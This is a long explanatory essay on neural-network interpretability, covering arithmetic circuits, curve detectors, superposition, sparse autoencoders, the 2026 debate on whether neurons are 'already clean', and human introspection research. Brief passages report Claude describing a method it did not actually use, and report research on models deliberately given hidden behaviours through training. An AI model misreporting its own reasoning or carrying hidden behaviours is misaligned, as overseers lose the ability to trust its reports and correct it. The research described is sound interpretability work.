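Multiplying 4 by 6 modulo 7 can be done by writing both numbers as powers of 3 and adding the exponents, 4 + 3 = 7. The powers repeat after six steps, so an exponent of 7 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 3. This is right, since 24 is three more than 21. When the researchers arranged the numbers by their exponents, they found that the network used a few circles and addition. Marr's warning applied here, because people had missed this short description by looking at the weights in the wrong order.

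### Curve detectors

Mathematicians understood clock addition long before anyone trained a network on it, but there is no agreed method for finding curves in photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that an image network called InceptionV1 learned a way to find them, although it was trained only to name what was in a picture.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines a family of ten neurons in an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels that face in a particular direction. A neuron that responds to clock faces and wheels might be detecting round objects, or something else that often appears with them, so the researchers tested in several ways whether these neurons detect curves.

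Researchers computed images from scratch to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible, and the result was always a curve. They also drew simple curves, which at the right angle produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron's response faded as the next one's rose.

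Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand, without seeing how one of the neurons had responded to them. The strongest responses came from pieces he had labelled as curves. But strong responses are rare, and when each piece was weighted by the strength of the response, curves and imperfect curves made up only 55% of the total. The researchers attributed most of the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, which they revealed by highlighting what had triggered the neuron. This is plausible, but the highlighting relies on the network's earlier detectors, some of which respond to curves, so it might show curves too readily.

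The weights show how the neurons work. The layer before contains simpler curve detectors, each of which looks at a small area. A later neuron has positive weights for the simpler detector at positions that trace out a larger curve, roughly like this:

```
. . . . .
. + + + .
+ . . . +
. . . . .
. . . . .
```

If small pieces of curve appear at those positions, the positive contributions add up and the neuron responds. Curves facing the wrong way reduce its response.

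The researchers then tried to rebuild the detectors without training, by writing a short program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers. They used only what they had learned about how the originals worked. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the hand-built neurons approximate the responses of the trained ones to drawn curves of many sizes and angles. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because a detector built from a description that left out an essential step would have failed.

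The match is only approximate, and drawn curves are much simpler than photographs. The trained neurons also have many small weights whose purpose Olah and colleagues could not identify. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve can also shift some of the responses by several standard deviations. The hand-built detectors capture the main method but not necessarily these oddities.

Understanding one family of neurons doesn't explain the whole network. Cammarata and colleagues expected the work on ten neurons to take a week, and it took months. Another neuron in InceptionV1 is polysemantic, meaning it responds to things people see as unrelated, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Even the list of curve detectors was incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activity as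 a few features from a long list, and found more curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones.

InceptionV1 has the same design as GoogLeNet, which mostly classified images by texture rather than shape in the cue-conflict experiment. A network can evidently contain good detectors for parts of a shape and still classify objects by texture.

### How a language model subtracts

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four general-purpose language models do arithmetic. It focuses on Llama3-8B, which reads numbers up to 1,000 as single symbols. The models had to give each answer without writing out any working.

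The researchers found the parts involved by running a calculation such as 226 − 68, replacing one part's activity with its activity from a different calculation, and measuring how much the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the network then raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on one operation.

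One of these neurons responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. This is a heuristic, a simple local rule that is right often enough to help but does not solve the task alone. Other neurons respond to results with a certain last digit, or with a certain remainder after division by a small number. Here is how the range neuron and two invented neurons of these other types could settle 226 − 68, if each gave one vote:

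| Rule that applies to 226 − 68 | 128 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total votes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Only 158 gets all three votes. None of the rules requires the full subtraction. The range depends only on the numbers being roughly 230 and 70, and the last digit depends only on their ending in 6 and 8. In the real model, the votes differ in strength and many more neurons contribute. Some respond to only one of the numbers, for instance when the first is even, and pass this on to later neurons instead of voting for answers.

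Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. They then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time and retested the model on sums it had been getting right. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other sums.

In a second experiment, the researchers worked out from the numbers in each sum which heuristics should apply, and switched off some of the neurons that implement them. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they checked.

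These results are hard to explain if the model has memorised each answer separately. One neuron can help with all 4,216 subtractions between whole numbers up to 300 that give a result from 150 to 180. But the model also doesn't seem to use a general method like the one taught in schools. Subtraction on paper always includes a step for the last digit, so damage to that step should affect every problem, whereas damage to a heuristic mostly affected the problems it covered. A general method would also get every problem right if carried out correctly, and Llama3-8B does not.

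The contrast with the clock is only partial, because a rule about last digits is itself arithmetic on a 10-hour clock. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that language models add using wave-like features similar to the circles in the small networks. Nikankin and colleagues accept that finding but consider those features one part of a larger mechanism.

They also point out that people chose which types of heuristic to look for, and that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently. The models studied are now old, and current chatbots can write out their working. Asking a model how it does arithmetic can't replace tracing the steps through its network, because Claude has described carrying the one for a sum that it added another way.

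### Is a list of heuristics an algorithm?

A set of heuristics is an algorithm in the literal sense, although the title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* suggests otherwise. A person with the list of heuristics could check which ones apply to a sum, add up the votes for each answer and choose the answer with the highest total.

Such a list can even be exact. Suppose it has ten rules for the last digit of the result, three for the remainder after division by 3, and ten for blocks of thirty numbers, from 0–29 up to 270–299. No two numbers in a block share both a last digit and a remainder. If all 23 rules were perfectly reliable, the right answer would therefore get three votes and no other number more than two, so the rules would solve every subtraction with a result from 0 to 299.

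Written subtraction still has the advantage that the same few steps work for numbers of any length, while the list needs another rule for every thirty additional results. A system that uses only such a list will fail outside the range it has learned, much like the networks that failed to add numbers longer than those they had trained on.

The neurons in Llama3-8B are also unreliable. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. Slightly more heuristics applied to the sums it got wrong, although the researchers had expected there might be fewer, but together those heuristics supported the right answer slightly less. Some neurons failed to respond to sums their rule should have covered, and others gave the right answer too little support. Researchers can't use such a small average difference to predict which sums the model will get wrong, so they have stated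 the general method but not the full process.

Some interpretability researchers think neural networks in general work this way. According to the heuristics hypothesis, everything a network does consists of simple rules, or heuristics, learned from examples, with the outputs of some rules serving as inputs to others. Networks would handle new situations by combining old rules in new ways, and planning or a model of the world would also be built from these rules. Supporters suggest that a single pass through a large model might involve between a thousand and a million of them.

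One objection is that the hypothesis is too easy to satisfy, because any computation, including the clock procedure, can be broken down into enough small rules. Its supporters admit this, but claim that people will be able to understand the rules. That claim could be false if a task depends on many parts of a network that mean nothing separately, because breaking the task into local rules would not make it understandable.

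The evidence for the hypothesis is also biased, because simple rules are the easiest for researchers to find. Nikankin and colleagues could not identify a pattern in 9% of the important neurons, and a language model's neurons are in general harder to label than those that handle arithmetic. The clock networks are a counterexample to any strong version of the contrast between heuristics and general methods, because with enough training on one narrow task, they replaced memorised answers with a procedure that works for every pair.

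### Several explanations for one network

All of this work assumes that an explanation that passes the tests describes what the network is doing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether more than one explanation could pass. They used networks so small that a computer could try nearly every possibility.

Their main example computes XOR, a basic logic operation that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

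| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values. Someone who looks inside the network should be able to see which of the middle columns it contains.

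Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two middle layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then looked for circuits, sets of connected parts that still computed XOR perfectly when cut out and run alone. They found 85 circuits, and the neurons in each could be consistently interpreted as steps in logic in about 536 different ways on average.

They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the steps of each. To test a match, they set a step in the algorithm to the value it would have for a different input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

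Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the middle layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced this number, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

The totals are somewhat less worrying than they look. A circuit that works may still work with a spare neuron added, and the search counts the larger version separately. A network may also contain two circuits that each do the job, one backing up the other, just as the pizza networks run several circles in parallel. Apart from small amounts of noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, which are too few to rule out many interpretations, whereas clock addition with 113 hours has 12,769.

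It is more serious when two different algorithms both succeed, because they can't both be the unique account of the same steps. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who want explanations only to predict and control a network may not need a unique one. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that start from different quantities and give the same predictions.

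That defence works as long as the rival explanations agree on every input and intervention that matters. Then they are equally useful, and we only have to give up the claim that one of them is *the* algorithm. If they disagree somewhere, at least one will predict wrongly there, even if both passed earlier tests. For example, the clock formula did reasonably well on the pizza network until Zhong and colleagues looked at pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

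An explanation of a network is more reliable when researchers have tested the parts it leaves out as well as the parts it includes. Running a circuit on its own shows that it can do the task, but not that the full network relies on it. Nanda and colleagues found that the network failed when they removed the five circles, and improved when they kept the circles and removed everything else. Other descriptions of the clock network may be possible, but they would have to give the same five circles the same importance.

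The labels on the arithmetic neurons leave more room for other descriptions of what the neurons do. Nikankin and colleagues gave a neuron a label if its strongest responses overlapped by more than 60% with the sums the label covers, and they tried only a limited set of ranges. They note that a neuron that responds when the second number is between 105 and 205 would get the label "100 to 200". That neuron would respond to 203, which the label excludes, so a single sum such as 290 − 203 would reveal the difference.

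## Attempts to read the neurons of large language models

Nikankin and colleagues could label most of the important arithmetic neurons partly because they knew which kinds of label to try. Nobody knows this for the rest of what a language model does, and for years many interpretability researchers doubted that most of its neurons had sensible labels. Their standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to label. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

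The cat-and-car neuron's activity alone doesn't show which of the two is in the picture. That distinction must depend on some other part of the network, so a list of what each neuron responds to would leave out how the network tells cats from cars.

### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, two neurons could store three features, such as cats, cars and bridges, with each feature having its own pattern of activity across both neurons. The three patterns can be drawn as arrows of equal length, 120° apart, with neuron 1's activity on the horizontal axis and neuron 2's on the vertical axis.

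A later part of the network can recover each feature by taking a weighted sum of the neurons, with the feature's own pattern as the weights. The cat score, for example, is 0.87 × neuron 1 + 0.5 × neuron 2.

| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat score | Car score | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bridge | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
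| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the picture shows only one of the three things, only that thing's score is above zero, so the two neurons can handle all three features. But neuron 2 responds equally to cats and cars, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. If a picture shows both a cat and a car, each one's score is halved, and if it shows all three things, the neurons' activity is the same as for an empty picture. The scheme therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

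Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a tiny network had to store 400 features in 30 neurons. It explains that the more features share the same neurons, the more easily two of them together can look like a third. Larger networks have much more room to store extra features this way, because a space with many dimensions contains a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

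If real networks work this way, it is largely arbitrary which features share a neuron. Cats could just as well have shared neuron 2 with bridges. A researcher would then learn little from studying neurons one at a time, and would have to separate the features first.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the autoencoder takes the activity in one part of the model, scores every feature on a much longer list, sets all but a few scores to zero, and uses the remaining scores to approximate the original activity. Training favours accurate approximations with few active features. In the small example, a good autoencoder would turn 0.87 and 0.5 into a score of 1 for one feature and 0 for the other two. Training doesn't require labels for the features. A person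 or another model names each feature later by looking at what activates it.

Autoencoders never reconstruct a model's activity perfectly, and what they leave out evidently affects its performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activity at a single layer with the output of one of the best autoencoders of the time cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a process through several layers requires several autoencoders, which can make the damage worse.

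The list of features also depends on researchers' choices, such as its length. In the small example, the activity for a cat and a car together is 0 and 1. An autoencoder with room for a fourth feature could treat this as a single feature, "cat beside a car", instead of two. Both descriptions reproduce the activity exactly, and the new one needs fewer active features, although the network has no separate part for cats beside cars.

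In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt by pointing out that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis made a great many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found areas of the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

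A random network has learned nothing, so any sensible features that an autoencoder finds in one must come from patterns in the text or from the method itself. The features it finds in trained models may still be real, but a readable list of them is weak evidence of that until researchers have run the same method on a random network and got clearly worse results.

### The claim that neurons are already clean

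In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been separating features that the network had never tangled. His opinion drew attention partly because he had helped to make the original case. At OpenAI he had worked on the curve detectors and co-written *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

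Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and services, so his employer benefits if people believe that networks are readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This doesn't make the claims wrong, but it is a good reason for other laboratories to repeat the measurements.

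Cammarata now says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays the claim from MIT Technology Review. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and people misnamed it. It should then also respond to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars. Anyone can test this with drawings, as researchers did for the curve detectors.

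*Zoom In* introduced superposition with a different example. A neuron for cars in InceptionV1 seemed to feed into several neurons for dogs, and Cammarata and Chris Olah thought that the network was storing information about the car in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. In the two-neuron example, the weighted sum recovers the information, and the overlap would be useless without it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 recovers the car from that combination of dog neurons. He also knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. This seriously weakens the example, though it can't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network.

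The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same pictures, but with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition implies that a network short of neurons should combine unrelated things in the same neuron. The neurons in his smaller networks instead covered broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for specific cars.

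These results show that neither the task nor a shortage of neurons necessarily makes a network unreadable. They are weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, because the improved version is a different network. Older designs may be harder to read neuron by neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on the directions in which a whole layer's activity varies most.

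*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier experiment that also suggests some caution about redesigned networks. A new formula for a neuron's output greatly increased the share of neurons in a language model that seemed readable, with little or no loss of performance. But the change may have hidden other features that no single neuron represents. A neuron can also seem readable because researchers have noticed its strongest signal and missed fainter ones.

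### Counting jobs

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. They found similar results in models with trillions of weights.

In most current language models, a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is called a pole. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive for the Titanic and strongly negative for cake recipes. The neuron has two unrelated jobs, but each of its poles has only one. Counting poles is reasonable because later parts of the model can treat the two signs differently, but the share with one main job is higher for poles than for whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron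 are independent, both poles have one main job in only about 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons still have two unrelated jobs.

The 90% also depends on how weak a response must be for the auditor to ignore it. One real neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor who counts only the strong responses finds one job for this neuron, but might find three by including the weaker ones. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises readers to treat the figure as a rough indication. He included it mainly because early reviewers wanted a number.

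Older estimates were far lower. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He credits the change to better tools and newer models. One tool looked only at the text before a neuron became active, so it described the Titanic neuron as responding to several unrelated things. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". But the audits used different models, tools and scoring, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't show the effect of any one of these.

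Cammarata thinks many of the remaining puzzling neurons result from what he calls "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy". As training went on, it came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These triggers would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but someone who had watched it develop would see that each step was a sensible extension of the last.

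The idea is attractive because it explains why these particular things share a neuron, which superposition leaves to chance. But it is easy to apply too generously, since people can connect almost any two things through a long enough chain of associations. A fair test would show people pairs of triggers, some from the same neuron and some from two different neurons, and ask them to rate how closely each pair is related without telling them which pairs share a neuron. If recursive generalisation is common, the pairs from the same neuron should score clearly higher.

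### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire published a more technical companion in November, with Cammarata among its five authors. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Much of the model consists of separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called the router selects a few of them for each token.

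Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of these neurons matter at any moment. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. As a rough guide, a model that typically gave the right next token a probability of 10% would now give it about 9.4%.

That is a small change, but Bushnaq's complaint about autoencoders applies here too. A method that leaves out many of a model's features may still raise the average loss only slightly, because most features are rarely needed. For example, a model could lose all its ability in a minor language with almost no effect on its average loss over mostly English text.

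AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and described each neuron in ordinary language. A separate model had to predict, from the description alone, when the neuron would fire (become strongly active).

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's activity, token by token, where it is strong | Recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored |
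| Write text that makes the neuron fire | Stronger firing than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

Random text is an easy comparison, which makes the 95% less impressive. If the description of the Titanic neuron were only "ships", a judge would still do well, because random passages seldom mention ships. Passages about other ships would be a harder test. A judge that is 95% accurate can also raise many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a hundred, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that make it fire and 95% of those that don't. Only about one in six of the passages the judge flags will make the neuron fire.

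For the simulation, the researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied the activity that the description implied. The 73% is a share of the damage that could be undone, which may be less than the total. If switching off a neuron did 100 units of damage and at most 80 could be undone, the simulation would have undone about 58. This is still better evidence than the 95%, because the simulated values were tested inside the model.

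Using a description of a neuron to write text that drives it beyond its usual range is also persuasive evidence that the description is correct. This would probably not have worked if the description had named something merely associated with the neuron's real trigger. There was similar evidence for the curve detectors, which responded much more strongly to drawn curves than to photographs.

Tigges and colleagues make a weaker claim than the one in the title of Cammarata's essay. They found that most neurons have either one kind of use or one that matters far more than the others, but they write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". A neuron for Colorado, for example, occasionally has a role related to tornadoes. They also judge neurons mainly by what the neurons do in the network rather than by whether the texts that activate them look alike.

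### What a neuron adds

Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) made the same shift from inputs to effects in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, so their support for neurons doesn't come from Goodfire's side of the argument.

Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. When a neuron fires, it adds one fixed pattern to that stream, scaled by its output and reversed if the output is negative. Shone and Dunlap translated these patterns into words with the J-lens, a technique based on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

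For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Judged by its inputs alone, it looks as mixed up as the neuron for citations and Korean. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They counted the occasions on which a neuron fired, not neurons, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons contribute only one concept. The method also translates everything into words, so it might overlook a contribution that has no good translation, although that contribution could be just as important to the model as "John".

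Together these studies make it much harder to maintain that the neurons of a language model are arbitrary mixtures. They are also the first sizeable evidence for what Ayonrinde and Jaburi called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that alien concepts play little part in what networks do. The evidence is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because the people and models that write the labels look for concepts they already have. People also would not always sort things by the concepts found. A neuron for "John" is easy to understand, but few people would group a hacking tool with a Gospel because both names include "John".

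### How many neurons a word needs

Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* relays three reactions from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of addition on a clock, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture of interpretability in a major way. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view, because he estimates that less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models is understood at all. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

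Potts made his comment before the companion papers appeared, and these contain more than a hunch. They do less to weaken Hilton's objection. Someone could know the main function of 90% of a model's neurons and still understand less than 0.01% of how the model works, if its workings depend mostly on how the neurons combine.

Tigges and colleagues reported their 2.9% figure for a single model. A group writing under the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026) later repeated the measurement on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token.

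| Family | Size of models, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold, to 286,000. If each of those neurons had a perfect ten-word description, the descriptions for a single token would fill about 7,000 pages.

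Part of the increase may come from the measure. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount for them, and they have to keep more neurons to stay within it. This seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference, but someone could check by allowing every model the same absolute rise in loss.

The replication also found that the model Goodfire chose looks sparser than it is. Besides the experts its router selects, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert. The replication group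 hasn't yet run that check on Goodfire's model.

None of this contradicts the 90%, because inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model uses, not how many jobs each one has. As of late November, a study to test the labels themselves was still to come. So far the replication shows that even if every neuron has only one job, far too many are active at once for a person to follow.

Superposition may also occur in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that it is unlikely in these neurons, because overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference. But Linsefors expects something like it in the residual stream, which has much more need for compression. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, similarly predicts that researchers will need one tool for the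 residual stream and another for attention, and he considers the neurons already fairly manageable.

### From named parts to a stated process

A neuron's label describes what one part does, but describing a process also requires saying which parts act on which, and in what order. In the two-layer network, the first-layer labels "dark T" and "light T" are not enough to explain the final neuron for T's. The explanation must also say that the final neuron adds their outputs and fires if either is active. One sentence can describe how three neurons are connected, but the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of neurons, and a thousand neurons feeding into another thousand can have a million connections.

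Even with most of the important arithmetic neurons labelled, Nikankin and colleagues could not predict which sums the model would get wrong.

For narrow tasks, researchers have also traced the connections between neurons. In November 2025 a group at the research organisation Transluce showed that circuits of neurons can be small and faithful to what the model does. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a language model made a verb agree with its subject. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. The group found small sets of neurons for the step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by altering their activity. This process can be stated in a few words as "find the state, then its capital", and most people would answer the question the same way.

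Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. Someone examining these neurons could therefore recognise what most of them represent without being able to say how much each contributes to the answer, or what would happen if several were missing.

The descriptions may also fail on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests trying them on gibberish, on prompts written to break a model's safeguards, and on invented patterns the model must learn as it reads. A neuron that behaves predictably in ordinary prose might behave very differently in these cases, which are often the ones people most want to predict.

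The same post proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt. Many neuron labels would fail this standard, since nobody learns much from seeing the Titanic neuron fire on a prompt about the Titanic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were more useful when the prompt gave no clue to the model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had deliberately been given a hidden behaviour through further training, and they could find the neurons behind it by comparing each neuron before and after that training.

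## What people and models say about how they recognised something

Asking a model how it recognised something would be much quicker than tracing the answer through its neurons. A doctor who spots a tumour can usually point to a shadow on the scan and say what is wrong with it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can give such explanations sincerely and still be wrong. Researchers have since tested language models' explanations too, by comparing them with what happened inside the model.

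### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in a bargain store. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then asked why.

| Position, from left to right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who chose it | 12% | 17% | 31% | 40% |

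If position made no difference, a spread this uneven would occur by chance only once or twice in a hundred such experiments. Yet nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have affected the choice, almost everyone said no.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They argued that when we explain a choice, we rely on general ideas about why people choose things, which a stranger could do equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this the same year by having people judge a job applicant from a file and say which details had influenced them. Outsiders who only guessed how such details would influence someone gave nearly the same answers. Most of the participants' reports were wrong. They were right about what had influenced their judgement of the applicant's intelligence,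 but so were the outsiders. A correct explanation is therefore evidence of inside knowledge only if it is more accurate than a well-informed stranger's guess.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that experimenters detect such influences by comparing many people, whereas each participant knows only one case. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking much more accurately when they think aloud while solving a problem than when they explain afterwards why they did something. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned whether position was the real cause of people's choice of stockings. Someone who looks at the stockings from left to right, and switches to the latest pair whenever it seems at least as good, will tend to choose a pair on the right even though she is judging by quality, as she says.

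This last objection is a good one, but it only partly defends the shopper's explanation. She would still have left out the habit of switching, and she would be wrong to deny that position made a difference.

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

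### Sorting strings of letters

Ten years before the stocking study, the psychologist Arthur Reber found that people could learn to sort things without being able to say how. They memorised strings of letters that followed a small set of rules, known as an artificial grammar. He told them that there were rules only after they had memorised the strings, then asked them to pick out new strings that followed the same rules. They were right about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they could not state the rules. Scores in later studies have usually been lower.

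Here is a much simpler grammar than Reber's. A string is either T, one or more Ps and a final X, or V, one or more Xs and a final P. Suppose someone memorises TPX, TPPX, VXP and VXXP, and then sees three new strings:

| New string | Follows the grammar? | Are all its pairs of neighbouring letters familiar? |
|---|---|---|
| TPPPX | Yes | Yes |
| TXP | No | No, TX is new |
| TPXP | No | Yes |

Reber thought people had unconsciously absorbed the grammar. But someone who only remembered which pairs of letters occurred would get the first two strings right and only the third wrong. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau trained one group only on the pairs, and that group sorted whole strings almost as well as people who had studied whole strings.

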